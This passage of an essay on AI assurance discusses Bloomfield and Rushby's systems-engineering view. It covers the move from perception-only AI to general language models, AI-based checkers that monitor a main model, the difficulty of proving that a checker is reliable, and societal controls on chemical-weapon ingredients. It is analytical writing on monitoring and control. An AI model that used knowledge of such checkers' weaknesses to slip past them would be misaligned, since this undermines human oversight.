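People who want assurance for the network itself can accept this approach for drones and reactors and still object that it covers little of what language models do. For example, a perfect limit on a model's spending would not prevent it from giving bad medical advice. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) provides much of the support for this objection. It places systems on a line from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". When AI only does perception, conventional engineering surrounds the network and can catch many of its errors. At the other end is a general language model with a few instructions and some tools, which people use for programming, research and correspondence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is then hard to specify and check.

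They also expect that checking such a system will probably involve more AI. They ask for AI-based checkers that differ from the systems being monitored and are "demonstrably more reliable" than them. Showing that a learned checker is reliable requires the same kind of argument about a network that the dependability perspective was meant to avoid.

Moving the problem to the checker still helps somewhat. A checker has one narrow task and gives a yes-or-no answer, so its errors are easier to count than a general assistant's. Developers can leave it unchanged while they retrain the main model, which keeps the test evidence valid for longer. Proofs and mechanisms that are out of reach for a large model may be feasible for a small one. But a checker may need to encode nearly as much chemistry as the main model to recognise nerve-agent instructions disguised in an unfamiliar way, in which case it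 could not be small.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond by widening the boundary of the system, which for the gravest harms extends beyond the AI system to society. Their suggestions include antidotes, better protection of likely targets and controlled access to the ingredients of chemical weapons. A limit on who can buy a nerve agent's ingredients works the same way whether the instructions come from a chatbot, a library or a chemist, so it needs no claim about any network. It supports the claim that few people will be able to make the weapon, but not that the model will withhold the instructions.
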